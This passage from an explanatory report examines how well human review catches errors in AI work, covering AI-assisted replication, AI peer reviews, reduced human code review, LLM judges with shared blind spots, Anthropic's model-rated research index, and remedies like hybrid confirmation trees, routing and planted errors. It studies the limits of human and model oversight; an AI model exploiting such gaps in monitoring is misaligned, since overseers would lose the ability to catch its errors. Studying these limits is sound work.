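| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

People who could look at the evidence did far better than the AI-led teams, which had to rely on ChatGPT, although those teams also had to work with a clumsy procedure. AI-assisted teams, which had access to ChatGPT, were about as good as human-only teams at reproducing results and proposing checks, but they found fewer than half as many major errors, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.006). Their lead on minor errors could easily be due to chance.

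An organisation that measured only the first row would have concluded that ChatGPT did no harm. Reproducing a result mostly means getting existing code to run, and the team can see whether the right number appears. A team looking for coding errors gets no such signal when it misses one. The AI-led teams' main problem was overlooking real errors. They did not report significantly more false ones than the other teams.

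Brodeur and colleagues studied errors that human researchers had made, so the experiment shows how people search for mistakes with an AI's help and is weaker evidence about how they review an AI's draft. No team consisted of ChatGPT alone, so it is unclear how much the people in the AI-led teams added. Participants received co-authorship however well they did, so some may have made little effort. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since surpassed. The AI-led teams showed little sign of catching up during 2024, but that is weak evidence of how they would do with a 2026 model.

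### What reviewers do with an AI's review

Scientific journals and conferences ask researchers to review one another's papers, and language models now write some of these reviews. The largest official trial took place at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review, for less than $1 per paper. The AI gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. People made the decisions with the AI review available to them.

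The organisers then invited authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee the review process to take a voluntary survey. Respondents rated statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors. But they also rated AI reviews as more likely to contain technical errors (by 0.22 points) and to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points).

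Among reviewers and senior researchers, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. This could be because the reviewers read the AI's comments critically and found that they already agreed, or because they ignored good ones.

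The pilot by Biswas and colleagues cannot settle this question. Every paper received an AI review, so they could not compare decisions made with and without one. Their survey drew about 2,000 responses about the AI reviews, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. It measured what participants thought of the reviews and did not count the errors anyone caught.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) evaluated AI reviews more directly in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper.

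The AI reviewers nevertheless made more incorrect criticisms than that top human reviewer. Most of these errors arose because the models lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of material across long papers and supplementary files, or exaggerated minor problems. An editor who is not a specialist would struggle to notice mistakes about a subfield's conventions. Checking a claim that something is missing may mean searching dozens of pages.

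The scientists spent 469 hours on the task, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. A reviewer who pasted an AI's five criticisms into a report would need more than three-quarters of an hour to check them that thoroughly. Asking a second AI for another opinion would not be an adequate substitute. Two AI reviewers raised the same issues far more often than two human reviewers did (21% compared with 3%), so they may well share blind spots. (Models that grade other models raise further problems of their own.)

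Some reviewers do submit AI-written reviews as their own work. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, studied all 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference. Detection software had labelled 21% of them as fully AI-generated. For 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the researchers compared how well the scores matched the conference's decisions. If one accepted and one rejected paper are picked at random, the accepted one has the higher average human score about 82% of the time. The figure for scores from AI-generated reviews is 71%. (Both count ties as half.)

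This correlation has several possible explanations. Reviewers who use a model to write their reviews may have been less careful anyway. The software classifies the text, so its labels don't show whether the model or the reviewer chose the score. The people who make the final decisions may also give less weight to reviews that look machine-written. Part of the gap may be statistical, since most papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. Accepted papers also aren't necessarily good ones.

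AI reviewers also tend to be lenient. When Baumann and colleagues had AI systems review 60 of the papers, GPT gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from human reviewers. Having a language model rewrite a paper raised its AI scores by another 0.45 points on average, although the rewriting was not meant to improve the science. A reviewer who signs an AI's report and score may therefore pass on leniency, or a bias toward a certain style, that he would not have shown himself. No person intervened in the simulation, so it doesn't show how much of this a reviewer would correct.

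### Four people and one AI critique

Reviewers who start from the same draft may think alike even if they choose their own scores. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) explored this with one paper that ICLR rejected in 2025. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a rating. Four newly recruited researchers, who could also open the paper, each assessed the critique and rated the paper.

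They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. On ICLR's scale, a 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and a 6 is just above it. The original four reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, ranging from clear rejection to clear acceptance. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique's long list of strengths and weaknesses may have anchored everyone's scores near the borderline.

Two of the four opened the paper, and both gave it a 5. All four found the work easier than an ordinary review, and three thought the procedure improved the quality of their output. The fourth, who had opened the paper, thought it reduced quality and worried that the critique might be biased.

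The result is only suggestive because the experiment involved one paper and four people. The recruits had different backgrounds from the original reviewers, whose ratings also came after the authors had replied to criticism. Nobody knows what rating the paper deserved, so the narrower range could mean that the recruits were more accurate, less accurate or merely more alike. The experiment also had no comparison group of recruits who rated the paper without the critique.

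If anchoring is the explanation, an editor could easily mistake ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6 for strong agreement among four independent experts. If all four ratings are based on one AI critique, they are closer to one opinion than four, and an error in the critique could affect every rating.

### Twice as much code, the same failure rates

Software companies have long required engineers to get a colleague's approval for a proposed change, called a pull request, before it is merged into the product. If the change later causes trouble, the team can revert (undo) it. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied this process at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year.

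The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the average reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

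The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. People still approved about half of pull requests without comment. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People were still writing comments on more pull requests than before, because the total had grown to about three times its old size. But the share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of these pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

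The failure rate did not rise, though one might expect it to if human review had been catching many serious errors. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all changes than before. The AI and the automated reviewers may have been good enough to make much of the human review unnecessary, or more defects may have been getting through and nobody had yet noticed or undone them.

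The merge rate doesn't show which of these readings is right because it depends on the reviewers. A team that approved everything without reading it would have a merge rate of 100%. Reverts are better evidence because they happen after review, but they count only faults that someone notices, traces to a particular change and fixes by undoing it. Many faults are fixed with a new change instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones in AI-written code. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the same repository than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

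Rapid growth can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a company eventually reverts 2% of its changes, but takes three months to discover each fault. If the number of changes doubles in those three months, this month's reverts equal only 1% of this month's changes, even though the code is no better.

He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. They could compare AI-written changes with others from the same developer in the same month, but developers may have given AI the safer tasks, so the comparison shows only a correlation. The company also had no group that doubled its output while keeping the old level of human review, so nobody can say how many defects the missing reviews would have caught. An approval without a comment also does not prove that the reviewer rubber-stamped the change.

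Studies of other projects disagree about whether people review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traceable AI use than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with traceable AI use and to 46% for the rest. Some of the rest probably contained undetected AI-written code, and reviewers with too much AI-written code to read may have had less time for other pull requests.

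*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) describes the opposite trend. The share of pull requests by AI agents that nobody reviewed fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by people. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), pull requests by four of five AI agents received more comments on average than those by people, although developers merged them faster. The studies cover different projects and count AI use differently, so all of these results may be right. All the studies are observational, and they measure reviewers' attention, which is only loosely related to how many errors reviewers caught.

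Reviewers seem to choose which changes to check. In the projects that merged some changes without review, people did not review 69% of the agents' changes to tests, but only 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed. This is sensible if a mistake in a test is less harmful than a mistake in the product, but developers also use tests to catch errors in the rest of the code, so an unreviewed faulty test may let through a bug in other unreviewed code.

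## Does human approval work when models grade other models?

AI developers need grades for far more answers than people can read. To test a new model, a developer may ask it thousands of questions and have another model, often called an LLM judge, mark the answers right or wrong. In training, such grades can determine which kinds of answer the new model learns to give, so it may also learn a grader's repeated mistakes. People approve the grades, often after reading only a sample.

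The people who approve the grades often could not have done the task themselves. Someone who cannot solve a graduate physics problem has little basis for judging when one model writes a solution and another marks it correct. Research on *scalable oversight* looks for ways around this problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes it as methods that could let people evaluate AI outputs even when direct checking has become too hard or too expensive for experts. For example, a model can write a critique of an answer, or two models can argue opposite sides in front of a judge. The paper cites an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw a model's critiques, though summaries are much easier to check than graduate physics.

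### Adding people's answers to a stronger model's

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested whether people can add anything to a model that usually outperforms them. They collected 1,886 questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and signs of deception, and put them to GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online workers. The workers answered questions instead of approving grades, but the researchers knew the right answers, so they could see when people would have been right to overrule the model.

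On the 952 questions in the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time. The researchers combined the two by using the workers' answer when the model reported low confidence. The best version of this rule was right 69.3% of the time, a gain of 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions. The researchers say their study was too small to detect such an effect reliably.

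The gain was small for two reasons. The workers were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have raised accuracy only to about 78%. The model was also about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not show where people could help. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

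Xu and colleagues also tried helping the workers with questions the model was least confident about. On 122 of these, the model was right 37.7% of the time and unaided workers were right 28.4% of the time. When workers saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation, their accuracy rose to 38.3%, less than one question ahead of the model. Most of the improvement came on questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On those it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Workers also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

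The unaided workers knew things that the model didn't. Someone who always picked the right side when the model and the workers' majority disagreed would have reached 53.3% accuracy on these questions, but nobody had a way to tell which side was right.

In another condition, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones, and people answered the ones it was unsure about. This helped with some long documents and factual searches. It failed on every deception question because the smaller questions covered the topic of the conversation and left out whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. For example, if the topic was gardening, people might be asked only about gardening.

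All of the participants were lay people, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might do better, especially on questions that need specialist knowledge.

### Finding a flaw and naming it

To compare models with experts, Recchia and colleagues assembled five sets of questions with long worked answers, covering medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, a constructed language. Some answers were correct and others contained errors that experts had identified or checked. A grader had to decide whether an answer was flawed and, for most of the material, name the error. Naming the error is a harder test, because a grader can reject a bad answer for the wrong reason.

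The table shows how often a human expert and two models from early 2025 judged correctly whether something was flawed.

| Material | Human expert | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 57.7% | 84.2% | 83.3% |
| Computer programs | 98.4% | 97.2% | 86.9% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 89.7% | 85.9% |
| Sentences in legal arguments | 89.5% | 71.8% | 89.0% |

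The medical result is the worst for human review. The clinician caught 44% of the flawed answers and rejected 8% of the sound ones, while o3-mini caught 78% and rejected no sound ones. The clinician named the expert-identified error in 34% of the flawed answers tested, compared with 66% for o3-mini. The cases were unusually hard because the researchers had chosen mostly questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly. On 97 of the original 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians who annotated the case chose the official answer, and the researchers excluded those questions from the test.

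The arguments about programs come closest to human approval of a model's grade. GPT-4 argued that a program did or did not work, and experts judged whether it was right. They caught 91.6% of the wrong arguments and rejected 6.6% of the right ones. At these rates, expert review would reduce errors only if the model's verdicts were wrong more than about 7% of the time. However, the programmers had to judge each program and supply test cases before they read any argument about it, which is closer to redoing the assessment than to approving it. A reviewer who read only the argument would probably catch fewer errors.

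When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, experts identified the flaw only 26% of the time, and o3-mini 24%. The researchers think the task may be partly ambiguous, since experts often disagreed about the flaw. Still, someone who approves a model's written reasons because its grade is right may be approving bad reasoning that will produce wrong grades elsewhere.

A Claude model assigned the scores for naming errors by judging whether each description matched the expert's, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured certain styles of explanation.

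### Graders that make the same mistakes

A grader is unlikely to reject a wrong answer that it would have given itself. To find out how often two models make the same mistakes, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree (*A*) with how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent (*E*):

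*κ* = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

A *κ* of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The model and reviewer with the shared blind spot in the earlier example agreed on 92% of cases, against 82% expected by chance, so their *κ* would be about 0.56. The full measure also accounts for how likely each model is to choose each option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

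Nine models then graded the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the right answers. The researchers also asked the same questions in multiple-choice form, which let them independently measure each model's accuracy and how similar its mistakes were to the grader's.

All nine graders gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%). Accuracy explained part of the pattern, since strong models resemble one another partly because they give the same correct answers. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader.

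Using a grader from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes. In a separate analysis of 130 models, Goel and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A panel of strong models could therefore agree on a wrong grade. These results are correlations from multiple-choice tests, and the researchers could not make a model less similar to its grader without also changing its ability. The models are now old, so the size of the effect may have changed.

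Human approval is also weaker when the grader makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose such a grader passes 920 of 1,000 answers, including 60 wrong ones, and rejects 80. A person who reviewed only the rejected answers would never see those 60. If she checked 50 of the passed answers at random, she could expect about three to be wrong. If she recognised the errors, she would have reason to doubt the grader, but most of the 60 wrong answers would remain undetected.

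### The case for model graders with spot checks

The evidence against human approval also supports letting models grade and having experts check a sample. In the medical test, o3-mini was much more accurate than the clinician. The legal test used only sentences on which the researchers' lawyers had largely agreed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the lawyers' verdict 89.0% of the time, and a single human expert matched it 89.5% of the time. Before the researchers removed the disputed sentences, the lawyers had agreed with one another on only about 80%. Scientists' higher overall ratings for GPT-5.2's peer reviews in 2026 also support using models as graders.

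A spot check also uses experts' time better. If an expert regrades 400 randomly chosen answers and agrees with the model on 90%, the true rate of agreement is probably within 3 points of that, whether the model has graded 10,000 answers or 10 million. The clinicians who annotated the medical questions spent a median of 29 minutes on each. At that speed, checking 400 answers would take about 190 hours, and checking 10,000 would take more than 4,800.

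Checking a grader against an expert works only if the expert is accurate enough to serve as the standard. Suppose a clinician who is right 58% of the time checks a grader that is right 84% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only about 55% of the answers, and the developer may conclude that the grader is wrong nearly half the time. A panel would be a better standard. On surgical questions, the majority vote of three clinicians matched the annotators' agreed verdict on 91% of sentences.

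Model graders are also poor at some tasks. All the models that Recchia and colleagues tested did much worse than the human expert on Lojban. On graduate science questions, o3-mini caught 96% of the flawed solutions but rejected 45% of the correct ones. If 10% of 1,000 solutions were flawed, it would reject about 500, around 400 of them wrongly. Developers should therefore sample passed and rejected answers separately for each subject.

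Newer models are probably better graders than these, which strengthens the case for using them. But as graders improve, fewer people are qualified to spot-check them. The case for model graders is stronger where experts can establish the right answer another way, such as by running a program, than where they can only offer another opinion.

### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the index rates tasks from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than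 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and no measured area was fully autonomous.

Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the company examined Slack messages and other internal documents, so the models had to rate the research from written records. Neither article mentions a human check of the ratings, such as having engineers rate a sample of their own projects and comparing the results.

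A check would be useful because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement, and small errors could change the headline figure. If Claude really led 20% of the work, and the grader misclassified one in ten of the tasks Claude led and one in ten of the rest, it would report 26%. The February figure gives some reassurance, because a grader that wrongly promoted one task in ten would have reported about 10% then, and the reported figure was under 1%. But there may have been fewer borderline tasks in February. Goel and colleagues' results do not show which way any bias would run, because they are about whether answers are right, not who did most of the work.

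Researchers can sometimes check a model's labels without asking a person. In a study of its programming tool Claude Code, Anthropic had a model classify sessions by the kind of work involved, then compared the labels with automatic records. More than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code contained code changes. The check is useful because the grader did not produce the records. But a record of changed code cannot show whether a person or Claude led the work, and outsiders cannot inspect the records.

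They also cannot see the Slack messages behind the index. They can read the definitions and check whether the figures are consistent, but they cannot rate the work themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since examined related evidence, using internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic gave it access to. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR concluded the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is consistent with the growing role for Claude described in the index, but it does not verify the 26%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that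 the company's redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the projects from the original records before seeing the model's ratings, then publish how often their ratings matched the model's without releasing the records.

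## Which changes to the review make it catch more errors?

An outside evaluator who rates a project before seeing the model's rating cannot be anchored by it, and an employer can have its own reviewers follow the same order in everyday sign-off. The employer can also change which cases reviewers see and how it finds the errors they miss. Most of these changes need no access to the model's workings. Some improve accuracy without helping reviewers catch a larger share of errors, because they mainly stop reviewers from changing correct assessments to wrong ones.

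### Judge separately, then compare

In ordinary sign-off, the reviewer has to decide whether to accept the model's assessment. A *hybrid confirmation tree* avoids that decision. One person judges the case without seeing the model's assessment. If the two match, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides the case.

If the bank handled the woman's credit card application this way, the officer would read her file without the score, see that she owes $1,800 and pays on time, and perhaps call her a good risk. Because the model recommends "decline", a second officer would read the file. The model's incorrect calculation that she is using 90% of her credit would not influence either officer, even if neither knew how the model treats a missing limit.

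On a yes-or-no question, the tree gives the majority answer of two people and the model. If each person is right with probability *h*, the model is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the model are both right. In the second, the model is wrong but both people are right, and in the third, the first person is wrong but the model and the second person are right. If DocBot is right 90% of the time and doctors are right 80% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second doctor in 26% of cases.

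By the same formula, the tree makes fewer errors than the model alone only if the square of a person's odds of being right exceeds the model's odds. Doctors who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the tree beats any model with odds below 16 to 1, which is an accuracy of about 94%. If DocBot became more accurate than that, the tree would add errors.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested the tree on ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 human judgements on skin cancer, bowel lesions, deepfakes, fake hotel reviews, rearrest and other matters. For each case, they combined the AI's answer with the unaided answers of every possible pair of people, then compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. In four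 of the datasets, the difference could be due to chance.

The tree nevertheless caught fewer of the AI's errors than people who had seen the advice. It was right about 12 points less often when the AI was wrong and about 10 points more often when the AI was right, so its detection rate and false override rate were both lower. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would do better whenever the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

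The difference comes from how each method settles cases where a person's own judgement differs from the AI's. The table shows how often the final answer was right in those cases.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same person, after seeing the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person, judging separately | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not they should have. When a second person judged the case from scratch instead, they often confirmed a correct AI answer. They did worse when the AI was wrong, because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. A hospital that worries far more about the AI's rare misses than about false alarms may therefore prefer to show doctors the advice, even though overall accuracy is lower.

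The tree needs no access to the model beyond its answers, but it takes more work than approval. Someone has to judge every case in full, and a second person had to judge between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. An employer can limit this burden by reserving its best people for the disagreements. When Berger and colleagues paired weak performers with strong second judges, the tree beat advice by 17 points, but with weak second judges it did 1 to 3 points worse than advice.

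The tree also helps only if people are reasonably good at the task. In the set of fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. The formula predicts an accuracy of about 70% for the tree, so that AI would do better deciding alone. The comparison was recalculated from old data rather than tested in a trial where staff worked this way. In practice, a first judge who knows that a colleague will settle any disagreement may take less care.

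### Let the model settle the cases it is confident about

A bank already uses routing if it sends an officer only the applications near the cut-off. To decide which cases to send to a person, an employer needs to know in which cases people do better than the model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) measured this in a fact-checking experiment.

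Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and had a chance of winning $20. The AI, GPT-4o, had no web access. The researchers calibrated its scores by grouping statements with similar scores and replacing each score with the share of true statements in its group. After calibration, about 70% of the statements that the AI rated 70% likely to be true were true.

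In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true, and saw the AI's probability for each one. If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, calling it true will be right 90% of the time, so the researchers could compare people with the AI at every level of confidence. People did better than the AI only when its probability was between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where following the AI would be right half the time, people were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

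In the second stage, new participants worked under several arrangements. The times in the table are averages over all statements, including those the AI settled alone.

| Who decides | What people saw | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | No AI prediction | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything | AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | – | 73.3% | None |
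| AI takes confident cases, people the rest | No AI prediction | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI takes confident cases, people the rest | AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Routing, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest, beat both the AI alone and people with AI help. Showing people the AI's prediction on their share of the cases added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.44), so almost all of the gain came from the division of cases. When people had to decide every case, seeing the prediction did help, and showing it as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing the exact probability.

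Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of people's mistakes in using the AI to overconfidence. Of the statements that first-stage participants rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring says that radiologists in another experiment judged their own ability well but gave the AI too little weight. Confident predictions made them more accurate, but uncertain ones made them less accurate than they were with no prediction. A hospital that sends radiologists the scans the AI is uncertain about might therefore do better to hide its predictions.

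Routing works without access to the model's workings, but it needs a confidence score and enough cases with known answers to calibrate that score. The loan officer has neither, while the bank may have both for loans it made, but not for applicants it refused. Routing also fails when the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answer is correct, as with GPT-5-mini on the deception questions.

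Even if the AI is well calibrated, one in 20 of the statements it rates as 95% likely to be true will be false, and routing removes the person who might have noticed. If the substituted credit limit had pushed the woman's score down to 600 instead of 672, the bank would have refused her without any officer seeing the file.

People have less to add when the model is better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, with web access. Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. The best routing rule would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. If people judged every statement with Sol's prediction in front of them, accuracy would fall to about 83%. These predictions assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. They also rely on an imperfect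 answer key. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, the key was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### Help at the start or a check at the end

An employer can also let people finish their work before showing them the AI's suggestions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) tested this with eight professional sleep scorers, who mark brief disturbances called arousals in overnight recordings of patients' brain waves, breathing and movements. The scorers could see the AI's suggestions either from the start or only after marking the recording by hand. The suggestions were either opaque, showing only the location of possible arousals, or transparent, also showing the AI's confidence, its threshold and the signals that had influenced it.

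The researchers report that in the later check, transparent help led to about 30% better performance than opaque help. They calculated this by dividing the scorers' results by the AI's own result on the same recording. Accuracy was measured by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false arousals. Scorers averaged 0.59 with transparent help and 0.52 with opaque help, a difference of about 13%. The rest of the 30% comes from the AI's lower score on the recording used for transparent help (0.66, compared with 0.75 on the other). Each condition used a different patient's recording, so differences between the patients may also explain some of the 13%.

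Whether the later check helped depends on the standard. Against the clinical annotations used to train the AI, the scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 by hand to 0.56 after the check, but against a consensus of experts it stayed at 0.57. With the check, the scorers found more of the 76 arousals in the consensus (64 instead of 53 on average), but also marked more false ones (90 instead of 61). They added many of the AI's suggestions, both right and wrong, and rarely deleted anything. The consensus came mostly from the scorers' own unaided work, which may have favoured the by-hand results. Even so, the improvement on the clinical standard may only mean that the AI's suggestions moved the scorers towards the patterns in its training annotations.

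The later check took longer. With opaque help, the median session lasted 38 minutes, compared with 18 when help was available from the start. With transparent help, it lasted 66 minutes, compared with 36. Six of the eight scorers preferred to have help from the start. One of them finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had flagged, and so would have missed any arousal the AI had not flagged. The same scorer praised the AI for marking "95%" of arousals correctly, and had the lowest accuracy of the eight against the consensus.

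Unlike a later check, this kind of transparency requires access to the model, because someone has to calculate which signals influenced each suggestion. It is most likely to help when it makes a mistake easy to see. In one experiment in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people accepted none of the AI's wrong answers when the explanation made the error obvious, although the researchers say this needs to be confirmed with more participants. The scorers could not spot errors so easily, because experts often disagree about what counts as an arousal.

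### A first answer, and a short lesson

A simpler way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to hide the model's assessment until they have entered their own, then show it to them before they make the final decision. The software needs only one extra screen, but the reviewer has to do the task instead of glancing at an answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) lists this approach among the remedies researchers have tried for over-reliance, along with delaying the AI's recommendation.

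*Cognitive forcing* designs push people to think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared three of these designs with two simple kinds of explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced how often people accepted wrong suggestions. The results also suggest that the effect of AI help depends on how inclined a person is to engage in effortful thinking.

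Reviewers need to accept correct suggestions as well as reject wrong ones. According to *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance, so *d* and *f* rise together. That can make outcomes worse overall when the model is rarely wrong. Making reviewers answer first may also anchor them to their own answer instead of the AI's. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people who disagreed with a correct AI adopted its answer only about a third of the time. Handing disagreements to someone else avoids this problem but costs more.

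Requiring reviewers to give their own answer first would probably have helped the Greek teachers, who could have worked out a fair mark before seeing the wrong one. It helps less when reviewers know little about the subject or aren't shown the relevant facts.

Employers often prefer training because they can give it once and leave the work unchanged. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching people how AI systems work and where they fail, with simple summaries of how well a model performs. But Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance. According to *Does More Advice Help?*, such lessons have helped only people with certain characteristics.

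This may be because reviewers learn from a general lesson that the model makes mistakes, but not which of its assessments are wrong. Those who take the warning seriously can only become more suspicious of all of them. Moehring told Krass that he would rather train people to combine probabilities from several sources, or build models that concentrate on information people overlook. He offered no test of either idea in the interview. Reviewers can also be trained with regular feedback on their own cases, but someone has to find out which cases were wrong.

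### Planted errors and repeated cases

An employer can find out what reviewers miss by planting errors. It takes closed cases with well-established answers, gives each a wrong assessment, and mixes them in with the day's work. The share that reviewers correct estimates *d*. The employer must keep a list of the planted errors so that it can withdraw any that reviewers approve before those errors take effect. This takes staff time and some secrecy, but no access to the model. It also gives reviewers a reason to keep checking when real errors are rare. Bonuses for accuracy can do the same, but they cost more as real errors become rarer.

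The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble real ones. The online workers who checked emissions figures caught most misspelt numbers but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. An employer who planted only misspelt numbers would overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch. It is safer to plant several kinds of error and report a detection rate for each. Past errors that customers, courts or auditors found are a good source, though they leave out kinds that nobody has found.

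Seeded errors can also change the behaviour they measure. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases and the employer plants errors in another 5%, reviewers see about six times as many errors as before. This may make them more alert, but also more willing to override correct assessments. The employer can't detect these false overrides from the planted cases, because the assessments in those cases are all wrong.

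Re-performing a random sample of cases fills that gap. The person who re-performs a case should see neither the model's assessment nor the reviewer's decision. If the employer has kept both, it can compare them with the new result and estimate *p*, *d* and *f* for real errors. The sample must include cases that the model settled alone, since that is where confident errors go unnoticed. A full judgement takes much longer than an approval, so an employer can re-perform only a small share of cases.

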